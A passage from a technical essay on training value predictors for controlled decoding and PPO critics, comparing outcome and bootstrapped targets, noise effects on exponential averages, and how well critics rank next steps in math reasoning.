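Whichever definition a developer chooses, the ending remains uncertain. Suppose every finished poem either succeeds or fails, and a careful judge can always tell which. Half of the unfinished poems have a 0.7 chance of success, and the other half have a 0.3 chance. A perfect scorer assigns each unfinished poem its correct probability.

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, includes the formula needed here. If p is the chance of success given the text so far, then

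variance of the outcome = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The average of p(1 − p) is the variance in the outcome that remains after reading the prefix, and the variance of p is the part the prefix explains. In the example, these are 0.21 and 0.04, which add up to 0.25, so the prefix explains 16% of the variance. The best guess is "success" when p is 0.7 and "failure" when p is 0.3, which is right 70% of the time. More data or a larger model can't raise either percentage, because the scorer already uses all the information in the prefix.

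Flipping 20% of the recorded outcomes at random lowers measured accuracy from 70% to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, just as errors in test labels would. The share of variance explained drops from 16% to about 6%, although the scorer hasn't changed.

This is close to the 63% accuracy of Mudgal and colleagues' scorers, but the similarity is a coincidence. They tested the scorers on finished responses, so the limit on prefixes doesn't apply unless they left out the end marker. For a finished response, the mean, the exponentially weighted value and the best reachable reward all equal its reward.

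The limit applies to predicting outcomes, whereas a decoder needs to rank prefixes. A scorer that accurately gives 0.7 to one prefix and 0.3 to another always ranks them in the right order, even though it mispredicts about 30% of the endings. Low accuracy on unfinished text is therefore weak evidence of a poor scorer. Judging the scorer requires comparing its predictions with the average outcome of many rollouts from the same prefix.

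A high rate can be equally misleading when the test mixes prompts, because a scorer can do well just by recognising which prompts are easy. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), over 99% of the variance in a critic's scores after 512 tokens was between mathematics problems rather than between attempts at the same problem.

*The Variance of Thought* (2026) shows that the variance in the final reward that remains after a prefix is the sum of contributions from the individual tokens that follow. Each token's contribution is the variance of the values that its alternatives lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For the choice between "endless", "new" and "like" in the first worked example, this variance is 0.19. If the finished poems' rewards have a variance of 0.49, this word accounts for nearly 40% of it and the later words account for the rest.

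Few tokens matter that much. After "Round the bowl he", the alternatives "swims" and "glides" probably lead to poems of almost equal quality. A scorer used for tokenwise control has to compare values at every token, and most of the differences will be tiny.

### How many rollouts separate two candidates

Suppose two candidate tokens lead to success with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and a developer estimates each by sampling n rollouts. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

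√((0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52) / n), or about √(0.5 / n).

The developer needs about 1,250 rollouts per candidate to bring the standard error down to 0.02, half the true difference of 0.04. With only four rollouts each, the better token scores higher 41% of the time, scores lower 32% of the time, and ties 27% of the time. If the developer breaks ties with a coin flip, the choice is right only 54% of the time.

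If each outcome independently has a 20% chance of flipping, the success rates move to 0.512 and 0.488. The difference shrinks to 0.024, and the number of rollouts needed rises to about 3,470 each. This is 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. Random flips raised the number of labels a reward model needs by the same factor.

The calculation assumes that errors on different rollouts are independent. A frozen reward model always makes the same error on the same text, but its errors can still be close to independent because each rollout is a different text. More rollouts won't remove a shared bias, such as one towards long poems.

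A trained scorer doesn't need thousands of rollouts from every prefix, because it can combine what it learns from similar ones. For example, training on "new" in one poem may help it score "fresh" in another. This works when similar prefixes have similar values, but it helps less when the difference in value depends on a detail of the particular poem, such as whether a rhyme is still available.

Confusing 0.52 with 0.48 has little effect at a single token, but the decoder may repeat the error throughout a response and change the text as a whole. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct a case with two equally good tokens in which the scorer overrates one. If it overrates that token by 8%, roughly the ratio of 0.52 to 0.48, the decoder will choose it about 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over 700 tokens, the decoder will choose it about 13 more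 times than it should, which is one standard deviation of the count.

### Why noise inflates an exponential average

Random errors in the reward cancel out of the mean in the long run, but they raise an exponential average, because an overestimate adds more to it than an equal underestimate takes away.

Suppose each reward includes independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s². The average of exp(λ × noise) is exp(λ²s²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives the effect on the exponentially weighted value:

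inflation = λs²/2.

Many papers use a temperature T = 1/λ, and in those terms the inflation is s²/(2T), where s² is the variance. With a standard deviation s of 0.5, the inflation is 0.125 at λ = 1 and 1.25 at λ = 10.

If every candidate had the same noise, the inflation would be constant and cancel out in the decoding rule. It becomes a problem when the reward model is less reliable for some candidates than for others. We can add a prefix C that always leads to a poem worth 0.5, but the reward model's scores for its endings vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5.

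| Prefix | True endings | Scores | Mean | Exponentially weighted value, λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0.6 | exact | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 or 0 | exact | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| C | always 0.5 | noisy | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

B and C look almost alike, but only B has a better ending for the decoder to find. If the decoder chooses C and steers towards the highest scores, it will reach endings that the reward model overrates. A scorer trained only on the noisy rewards can't distinguish spread that comes from real differences in quality from spread that comes from the reward model's errors. More rollouts won't help, because they only make the estimate of the inflated value more precise.

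Random flips of a yes-or-no outcome inflate the apparent success chance of the worst prefixes most. With 20% of outcomes flipped, a success chance of 0.7 becomes 0.62, while a chance of 0.01 becomes 0.206. If two candidate tokens have these chances and λ is large, the decoder should multiply the odds of the better token over the worse one by 70, but it will multiply them by only 3.

Even without noise, an exponential average can be harder to estimate, because a few high rewards dominate it. The table shows how many rollouts it takes to get within about 10% of the factor that multiplies a token's probability, assuming Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 0.7.

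| λ | Rollouts, mean value | Rollouts, exponentially weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 63 |
| 2 | 196 | 610 |
| 5 | 1,225 | about 21 million |

Zhou and colleagues' theoretical guarantee depends on the same quantity, the spread of exp(λr) relative to its average. With yes-or-no rewards, this spread grows much less as λ increases. A prefix with an even chance of success never needs more than about 100 rollouts at this precision, however large λ is. Their mathematics results are therefore a favourable case, because the reward is exact and takes only two values. The scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's labels are neither exact nor limited to two values.

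The best reachable reward is even less reliable. If ten endings are all worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score will average about 1.27, and with 100 endings it will average about 1.75. The mean stays at 0.5, so noisy rewards are a reason to prefer the mean even for a decoder that steers the whole response.

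## Training on final outcomes or on the scorer's own later predictions

A developer who decides to predict the mean future reward still has no correct values to train on, because the data contain only one ending for most prefixes. Mudgal and colleagues tried two substitutes. CD-FUDGE trains the scorer on the reward of that one ending, and CD-Q trains it on a target built from its own predictions one token later.

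### The two losses

Let x be the prompt, y a finished response, and y≤t its first t tokens. V_θ is the scorer's prediction, where θ stands for the adjustable weights of its network. If the developer knew the true value V, the natural loss for one response would be

½ Σₜ (V_θ(x, y≤t) − V(x, y≤t))²,

which adds up the squared errors over all prefixes. The ½ only simplifies the gradient.

CD-FUDGE replaces the unknown V with r(x, y), the reward of the finished response:

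CD-FUDGE loss = ½ Σₜ (V_θ(x, y≤t) − r(x, y))².

Every prefix of a response therefore has the same target. If a poem about a goldfish earns 1.5, the target is 1.5 after the first word, after the tenth and at the end.

CD-Q has a separate target vₜ for each prefix:

CD-Q loss = ½ Σₜ (V_θ(x, y≤t) − vₜ)²,

where

vₜ = Σ_z p(z | x, y≤t) × V_θ(x, y≤t, z) before the end marker, and

vₜ = r(x, y) at the end marker.

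Here z runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p(z | x, y≤t) is the base model's probability of writing z next. The target is the average of the scorer's predictions one token later, weighted by the probability of each token. Training uses an actual reward only at the end marker.

The target vₜ depends on the same weights that training adjusts. Mudgal and colleagues therefore apply a "stop gradient", so each update treats vₜ as a constant and changes only the prediction for the current prefix. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by moving the later predictions towards the earlier one, even though the later ones are closer to the reward.

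### A tree with two steps

Suppose a response has only two tokens. The base model writes *a* first with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the response earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. After *b*, it always earns 1. The value of the prompt alone is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76.

With CD-FUDGE, the target at the root is 1 in 76% of rollouts and 0 in the rest. A prediction of 0.76 has the lowest average squared error, so the scorer approaches that value with enough rollouts.

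With CD-Q, the target at the root is 0.6 × V_θ(*a*) + 0.4 × V_θ(*b*). If both predictions are right, this is 0.76 every time. If the scorer underrates *a* by 0.1, the target becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, which is 0.06 too low. Sampling more responses from the root won't correct this error unless the prediction for *a* improves.

| Target at the root | Possible values if later predictions are right | Variance | Error in the average target if the scorer underrates *a* by 0.1 |
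|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward (CD-FUDGE) | 0 or 1 | 0.182 | 0 |
| Prediction for the one token sampled next | 0.6 or 1 | 0.038 | −0.06 |
| Average over all next tokens (CD-Q) | 0.76 | 0 | −0.06 |

The middle row is the textbook method, temporal-difference learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton, who showed on a random walk with five states that it could learn faster and from less data than training on final outcomes. CD-Q also removes the variance from sampling the next token.

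In this example, averaging about 51 outcomes gives a standard error of 0.06. With fewer rollouts, the bootstrapped target is typically closer to the truth despite its bias, and with more rollouts the outcome average is closer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 1,200 training runs in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic's predictions and compared it with GRPO, which has no critic. Larger batches reduce variance but not bias, and on short maths problems GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO once each update used about 1,000 responses.

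The error at *a* need not last, because CD-Q also trains that prediction. Suppose all predictions start at zero, and each pass through the data sets every prediction to its current target. The first pass corrects the predictions for finished responses, the second corrects those at *a* and *b*, and the third corrects the one at the root. At this rate, the reward of a sixty-token poem would take about sixty passes to affect the prediction at the prompt, whereas CD-FUDGE uses the reward at every prefix in the first pass. A real network generalises between similar prefixes, which can speed this up but can also spread mistakes. Mudgal and colleagues made only one pass through their data in the preference experiment, so CD-Q relied heavily on this generalisation.

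### What the convergence theorem assumes

Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on CD-FUDGE's loss leads to the same solution as training on the true values V. The main step is to expand the squared error into V_θ² − 2V_θr + r². The last term doesn't depend on the scorer, and the middle term is linear in r, so on average r can be replaced by its mean, which is V for responses written by the base model. The same argument applies when r includes independent noise with mean zero.

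The proof also assumes that the loss doesn't change too abruptly as the weights change, that the gradients have a bounded average squared size, and that the loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. The last condition requires the loss to be steep wherever it is well above its minimum, so training can't stall at a poor solution. A neural network's loss isn't generally guaranteed to meet this condition.

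Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem describes the result of unlimited training, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions from a particular dataset. Mudgal and colleagues don't prove that the version of CD-Q they used converges, but they cite a proof for a modified version.

### Small errors over many tokens

CD-Q's training loss can be low while its values are inaccurate. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that when a method bootstraps one step at a time, the error in a value equals the sum of the one-step mismatches from that point to the end. Suppose each prediction in a sixty-token poem is 0.02 higher than its target. The squared error per token is only 0.0004, but the prediction at the start is 1.2 too high. If the mismatches were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical error would be about 0.15.

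In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained two versions of DQN, the algorithm that inspired CD-Q, one with 1-step targets and the other with 64-step targets. As the lock grew from 256 positions to 4,096, the 1-step version's performance fell faster, and its value errors were high. The comparison with CD-Q is imperfect because DQN's target uses the best next action instead of an average, which adds a tendency to overestimate.

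A target that looks k steps ahead is a compromise between CD-Q and CD-FUDGE. It equals the scorer's prediction for the prefix k tokens later in the same rollout, or the final reward if the response ends first. With k = 15, information about the reward of a sixty-token poem reaches the prompt in four steps instead of sixty. A common variant mixes all the possible values of k. With D tokens left to write, the target is

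(1 − m) × [V₁ + mV₂ + m²V₃ + … + m^(D−2) V_(D−1)] + m^(D−1) × r,

where Vₖ is the prediction k tokens later and m is a number from 0 to 1. Most papers call this number λ, but it has nothing to do with the λ in the decoding rule. Setting m = 0 gives the one-step target from the middle row of the table, and m = 1 gives the outcome target. In the tree, m = 0.5 halves the error caused by *a* to 0.03 and gives a variance of 0.074, compared with 0.182 for outcome targets.

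The best m depends on the length of the response. At m = 0.95, the final reward's weight in the target is about 5% when sixty tokens remain and almost zero when a thousand remain. There is no general rule for choosing m. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) derives error bounds that depend explicitly on k and m, but notes that the efficiency of bootstrapping remains hard to analyse in theory.

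### Text from another model, and the cost of averaging

CD-FUDGE learns the value of a prefix under whichever model wrote the training text. Suppose a second model chooses *a* and *b* equally often and succeeds 90% of the time after *a*. Outcome targets from its responses average 0.95 at the root. This is the correct value for the second model, but the base model's value is 0.76.

CD-Q can in principle learn 0.76 from the same text, because its target weights the next tokens by the base model's probabilities. Its training therefore requires those probabilities, but not responses generated by the base model.

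The target also includes predictions for tokens that the text doesn't contain. If the second model never writes *a*, no training example corrects the scorer's prediction for *a*, which has 60% of the weight in the target. If that prediction were 0.9, the root's value would be 0.94, almost the same mistake as CD-FUDGE's.

Using a target that spans several steps brings back some of CD-FUDGE's problem, because the other model chooses the k tokens before the prediction. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to cross a giant maze, and the training data came from a different controller. Performance improved as the targets grew to four steps, then got worse with longer ones.

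Averaging over the vocabulary could also take a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a sixty-token poem would need about six million predictions if the scorer had to read each candidate separately. A scorer that outputs a value for every possible next token at once avoids this. Mudgal and colleagues count one call to the scorer per generated token, which suggests theirs works this way. But the base model must still process each training text, or the developer must store its probabilities.

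*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) trains a scorer on the base model's own responses, using the mixed targets described above. During decoding, the scorer rates only the tokens with the highest probability under the base model. By the paper's compute formula, a scorer as large as the base model that rates 20 candidates per token makes generation take about 21 times as much compute as unguided generation. Best-of-10 with a reward model of that size takes about 20 times as much compute as unguided generation.

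### Recent comparisons in language models

Recent work on critics for maths problems mostly favours outcome targets. *VAPO* (2025) recommends m = 1 for the critic, and *Le Critique* (2026) and Wei and colleagues also use it. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons: the final reward loses its influence over a long response when m is below 1, and training on targets that contain the critic's own predictions tends to be unstable. They also argue that variance is less of a problem for language models, which usually receive only one reward at the end, than in video games or robotics, where the return adds up many rewards.

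Their experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. It used m = 1 for the critic and a lower setting for the language model's updates. When both used the same setting, accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 41.9% to 29.4%. But three of the four scores in that test are identical to those from a run in which the critic kept m = 1 and the language model's setting rose to 1. The drop therefore probably reflects the change to the language model's updates, not the critic's targets.

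In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) report a cleaner comparison. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, and changed only the critic's target, from a bootstrapped one (m = 0.99) to the final reward. Training became more stable. The critic had appeared to explain nearly all the variance in its bootstrapped targets, but those targets contained its own earlier predictions, so the close fit was weak evidence of accuracy. This was one small test, and the critic's language model kept changing during training.

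*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for a critic that chooses among four possible next actions of a bug-fixing agent. The agent solved the most problems when the critic was trained with m = 0.7, ahead of both outcome targets and one-step targets. The critic learned from 80,000 attempts by several versions of the agent, and its prompt identified which version had made each attempt. The critic steers the agent without retraining it, so this use is closer to controlled decoding.

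The difference may come from the number of steps. A software agent's step is a whole action, so its critic has far fewer predictions to chain together than one that scores every token of a long proof. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) also used longer steps, bootstrapping over passages of a mathematical solution. Their scorer chose better solutions than one without bootstrapping in three of four comparisons on a 500-problem test. The largest gain was from 56.2% to 58.4%, or 11 problems. They also changed the reward to depend on length, so the gain may not come from bootstrapping.

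Outcome targets also provide little distinct information within a single response. The sixty prefixes of a poem provide sixty training examples, but all of them share one random outcome. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, attribute noisy value functions to this nearly identical supervision. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports a related problem. The true values, estimated from many continuations, often changed sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. A scorer this flat would be a poor guide for choosing the next token. The paper attributes the flatness partly to applying the squared error at every token when the only reward comes at the end, which penalises variation between predictions.

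*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares, for robots, training on final outcomes with bootstrapping, which trains on the scorer's own later predictions. On one set of tasks, the squared error was 0.05 with outcome targets and 0.06 with bootstrapped ones, but a measure of consistency over time rose from 0.24 to 0.87 with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping trains neighbouring predictions to agree, so the greater consistency is expected and doesn't prove that the values are more accurate, since some true values jump from one step to the next.

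*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) combines both kinds of target with the Bradley-Terry loss in a single reward model. One added loss pulls each prefix's score towards the model's score for the finished response, and another pulls it towards the score one token later. Human labels train the scores of finished responses directly, so the design avoids training a separate scorer from a reward model, the step where controlled decoding lost accuracy. However, the prefix scores reflect continuations in the labelled data, which the base model may not have written.

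### Predicting length, a reward without noise

Mudgal and colleagues also trained both scorers on the reward log(T/1024), where T is the number of tokens in the response. This reward depends only on length, so it has no annotator or reward-model error. A 60-token response always earns −2.84, and a 120-token response always earns −2.14.

Both scorers worked well with tokenwise control. With blockwise control, CD-Q matched best-of-K, but CD-FUDGE did much worse. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the lengths of finished responses from the Reddit test set. CD-Q's predictions followed the actual lengths much more closely. The researchers suspect that the noise in CD-FUDGE's predictions explains its poor blockwise results.

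The length of a finished response is known exactly, so the noise in CD-FUDGE's predictions must come from how it was trained or tested. Its training targets for the same prefix vary even though the reward is exact. After the same 20 tokens, one rollout might stop at 30 tokens and another at 300, which gives targets of −3.53 and −1.23. CD-FUDGE fits such targets at every unfinished prefix, and the errors it learns there can affect its predictions for finished text.

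The difference in training text is another possible explanation. If CD-Q was trained on Reddit users' replies and the test responses also came from Reddit users, the similarity between the two gave CD-Q an advantage over CD-FUDGE, which was trained on the base model's responses. Training both scorers on the same responses would separate the effect of the training target from the effect of the data.

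On human preference pairs, CD-Q's advantage disappeared and the two scorers practically tied. Something else may have limited both scorers, such as the change from Reddit to Anthropic's dialogues. Or helpfulness may be harder to predict from text than length, which would have made CD-Q's later predictions less accurate and caused bootstrapping to pass on more error. The test could also have missed a real difference. If 20% of the test labels were flipped and the two accuracies were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true gap of five or six points in either direction.

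The tie is a problem for the remedy that Mudgal and colleagues propose, because CD-Q already used bootstrapping, a standard way to reduce the effect of random outcomes, and was no better on preference pairs. Changing the target also can't remove the reward model's fixed errors. A value-learning method for noisy rewards would have to do something that CD-Q doesn't.

A researcher could test the noise explanation directly on the length task by adding random noise to the reward and retraining both scorers on the same text. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, roughly equivalent to doubling or halving the length, would increase the variance of every CD-FUDGE target by 0.49, but it would directly affect CD-Q's targets only at the end marker. Comparing each scorer with its noise-free version would show how much accuracy each one loses to the noise.

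## How well learned values rank next steps when rewards are reliable

Math problems can test value prediction with almost no label noise, because a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The program may misread an answer, or accept a correct one that rests on faulty reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on annotators' tastes. If value predictors still rank unfinished solutions badly on these problems, then prefix scorers can be weak even without noisy human labels. Most of the evidence comes from critics trained with PPO.

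### Error, calibration and ranking

A value predictor can be accurate in three ways. Its predictions can be close to the true values. It can be calibrated, so that about 90% of the prefixes it scores at 0.9 lead to success. It can also rank well, giving the better of two continuations of the same prefix the higher score, and a decoder depends mostly on this ranking.

Suppose an easy problem has two possible next steps, with success chances of 0.92 and 0.88, and a hard problem has two with chances of 0.12 and 0.08.

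| Critic | Scores, easy problem | Scores, hard problem | Average error | Calibrated | Picks the better step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the problem | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.02 | Yes | Half the time |
| Halves every true value | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.25 | No | Always |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 | Yes | Half the time |

The critic whose values depend only on the problem explains 99.8% of the variance in the true values, but it ranks two possible next steps no better than chance. The critic that halves every value has a much larger error but always ranks the better step higher, and a developer could undo the halving by doubling λ in the decoding rule.

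The usual training loss is the average squared error against the final result, called the Brier score when outcomes are yes-or-no. It would be 0.0900 for the critic that recognises only the problem and 0.192 for the one that halves every value, so the critic that cannot rank the steps has the lower loss. A perfect critic would score 0.0896. Once a critic recognises how hard each problem is, learning to rank the steps therefore lowers its loss by less than half a percent.

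### Critics compared with rollouts

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested PPO's critics on grade-school and competition mathematics, using language models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the language model finish it 256 times and took the fraction of answers that were correct, which has a standard error of at most 0.031. They also tested VinePPO, which replaces the critic with an average over rollouts from each step (nine by default).

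A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. For the larger model on competition problems, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. Both figures depend on how many prefixes are almost certain to succeed or fail. VinePPO can never be correct about a prefix with an exactly even chance of success, because the closest estimates nine rollouts can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 from one half. The critic also made large errors, often giving high values to hopeless prefixes and low values to promising ones.

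The critic was worse at ranking next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the step with the highest true value. Its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. VinePPO usually found the best step, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect with a few rollouts. Yet the critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which researchers usually take to mean that a critic is well trained. These critics resemble the one in the table that recognises only the problem.

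The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where prediction should be easier because less remains uncertain. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more. VinePPO's estimates became more accurate towards the end because the language model's continuations varied less.

Most steps hardly changed the chance of success, but a few changed it a lot, and a useful scorer has to recognise those few. One problem gave f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and asked for g(4). The model should have solved f(x) = 4, but it set x to 4 instead, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step. Every later step left the estimate unchanged.

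Replacing the critic with rollouts improved test accuracy for both models on both sets of problems. On competition problems, the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy with one ninth of the updates and in one third of the time. The larger model needed about 36% of the updates and two thirds of the time, even though each update took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO. Accuracy also rose as the number of rollouts per step increased from one to three to nine. The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so this is good evidence that the critic's errors limited PPO's accuracy. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from poor ranking, because rollouts also make the overall level of the estimates more accurate.

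### Rising or falling chances of success

A critic could also be tested on whether its predictions rise when a solution improves and fall when it gets worse. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the language model correctly derives sin²x = 0 and then gives x = 0 as the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

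They tested this on 64 training problems, with eight responses to each. They chose nine points in every response, from 10% to 90% of its length, and ran 128 rollouts from each point. They then measured how often the critic's value estimates and the rollout estimates moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, agreement fell from 50.34% at the first checkpoint to 45.91% at the last.

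50% isn't quite the right baseline for the final figure, which looks worse than guessing. A prefix's value is the average of the values that can follow it, so rises and falls balance in size but needn't be equally common. For example, a prefix with a value of 0.9 might rise to 0.95 about 95% of the time and otherwise fall to 0. Always predicting a rise would then be right about 95% of the time, and always predicting a fall about 5%. A critic whose values drift steadily up or down could therefore score above or below 50% without being able to tell good steps from bad ones.

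The squared-error loss's penalty on variation between predictions, which *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* identified, may contribute to this weakness. When every position in a response has the final reward R as its target, the average squared error splits into two parts:

(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response.

The second part, the penalty, does harm only because training is limited; with unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the total loss. In the paper's experiments, PPO's critic became better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones during training, while its predictions within each response became flatter. Applying the loss at only three or four widely spaced positions reduced the critic's squared error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position.

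*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure, with two examples. The critic's value didn't fall at the step containing an error that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting the success of the final answer, not the correctness of the current step. But if an error makes a wrong answer likely, the true chance of success falls at that step, so it seems more likely that the critic failed to detect the error.

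### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around a consequence of Bayes' rule. If a response has a chance V of succeeding, its odds are V/(1 − V), and its log-odds, written logit V, are the natural logarithm of the odds. When the language model adds a token,

logit V(after) − logit V(before) = ln [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)].

One probability is how often the token comes next among continuations that eventually succeed, and the other is how often it comes next among those that eventually fail. The identity requires a yes-or-no reward, a fixed language model, and a value strictly between 0 and 1.

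The same calculation works for whole steps as well as single tokens. Suppose a partial solution has a 50% chance of success, and one step comes next in 30% of the successful continuations and 10% of the failing ones. Taking that step triples the odds, so the value rises to 0.75 and the log-odds rise by ln 3, or 1.10. If the following step is half as common among successes as among failures, the odds fall from 3 to 1.5 and the value falls to 0.60.

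An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. The critic in TPPO (short for Tracking-Value PPO) outputs one number per token, adds up all the numbers so far, and applies the sigmoid function to the total. Training uses binary cross-entropy, a loss equal to −ln V after a success and −ln(1 − V) after a failure, where V is the critic's prediction. The number at token 20 affects every prediction from there on, so its gradient combines the errors of all those predictions:

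gradient for the number at token i = (1/T) × Σ (V̂ₜ − R), summed over t from i to T,

where T is the response's length and V̂ₜ is the prediction at token t.

This loss doesn't force the numbers to equal the true log ratios. An ordinary critic with a sigmoid output could represent the same values, because each of its predictions can depend on the whole prefix. The sum makes some patterns easier to learn but doesn't add information.

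To separate the critic's design from changes in the language model, Wang and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained three critics. The table shows how often each critic agreed with the rollouts on the direction of change, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Critic | All nonzero changes | Changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.51% [49.15, 51.79] | 51.19% [49.57, 52.69] |
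| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.70% [49.29, 52.13] | 51.14% [49.54, 52.74] |
| Summed, cross-entropy | 52.71% [51.67, 53.77] | 53.94% [52.59, 55.33] |

The summed critic scored 2.0 points higher than the ordinary critic with the same loss, and 2.8 points higher on the clearer changes. The improvement is probably real, but the summed critic still got the direction wrong 47% of the time.

Noise in the reference values could make the critics look less accurate than they are. With 128 rollouts, the standard error is up to 0.044 for a value and about 0.063 for the difference between two values. The first column of results counts every nonzero difference, including many whose direction may be due to chance. If 20% of the reference directions were wrong at random, the earlier correction for errors in test labels would put the summed critic's true agreement at 54.5% and the ordinary critic's at 51.2%.

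This much noise can't explain scores so close to 50%. A critic that agreed with the true direction 70% of the time would score 50.7% only if about 48% of the reference directions were wrong. Scores are only slightly higher in the second column, which leaves out the noisiest comparisons.

### A small gain in ranking and a large gain in accuracy

When Wang and colleagues used the summed critic in PPO, average accuracy on seven math problem sets rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points are surprisingly large for a critic only about two points better at predicting the direction of change.

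In the main experiments, PPO used the critic only as a baseline subtracted from the final reward, which explains part of the difference. For a correct solution, a token written when the critic predicted 0.9 got an update weight of 0.1, and one written when it predicted 0.3 got 0.7. The reward determines whether the tokens become more or less likely, and the critic only changes by how much. A critic can therefore help by predicting the overall chance of success more accurately, even if it ranks next steps no better. The summed critic had lower errors at every tested position in solutions to competition problems.

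Changing only the loss gives further evidence that training can improve without better ranking. PPO did better when its ordinary critic used cross-entropy instead of squared error, although the switch had almost no effect on the direction of change in the frozen-model test. The summed critic also needed cross-entropy, and its training run deteriorated early with squared error.

Ranking may still matter somewhat. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues set the strength of nearly all updates to the predicted change in value from one segment of the solution to the next, and the summed critic still led to higher accuracy. Small differences can also build up when the critic and the language model train together. Over the last four checkpoints of the main run, the summed critic was 3.9 to 6.8 points better at predicting the direction of change.

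Wang and colleagues report a much larger improvement on another measure, but it provides little evidence about the critics. They compared the sign of each update weight with the sign of a reference weight, computed with rollouts in place of the critic. Over the last four checkpoints, agreement was 15 to 20 points higher with TPPO. The reward is 0 or 1, so the reward minus any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 is positive for a correct response and negative for an incorrect one, however poor the prediction. The reference weight has the same sign unless all 128 rollouts end the same way as the original response, in which case it is zero and the measure counts a disagreement.

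The measure therefore depends heavily on how often the rollouts are unanimous. Unanimous rollouts at two neighbouring points usually give the same estimate, so the share of neighbouring pairs with different estimates roughly indicates how often the rollouts were divided.

| Training step | Different estimates, PPO | Different estimates, TPPO | Difference, points | TPPO's lead in sign agreement, points |
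|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 53.4% | 68.2% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5% | 67.3% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The last two columns differ by at most two points at every checkpoint. Nearly all of the apparent improvement can come from differences between the two language models' responses, even if the critics are equally good.

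TPPO's accuracy gain also depends on the PPO run it is compared with. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, ordinary PPO brought the same 8-billion-parameter model to 48.5% on nearly the same benchmarks, higher than TPPO's 45.9%. That paper used different training problems, and GRPO also did much better in its experiments. Training the critic at fewer positions added 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, where PPO had done worse than GRPO, but only 2.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, where PPO was already strong. TPPO's advantage might also shrink against a stronger PPO baseline.

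### Agents that act over many steps

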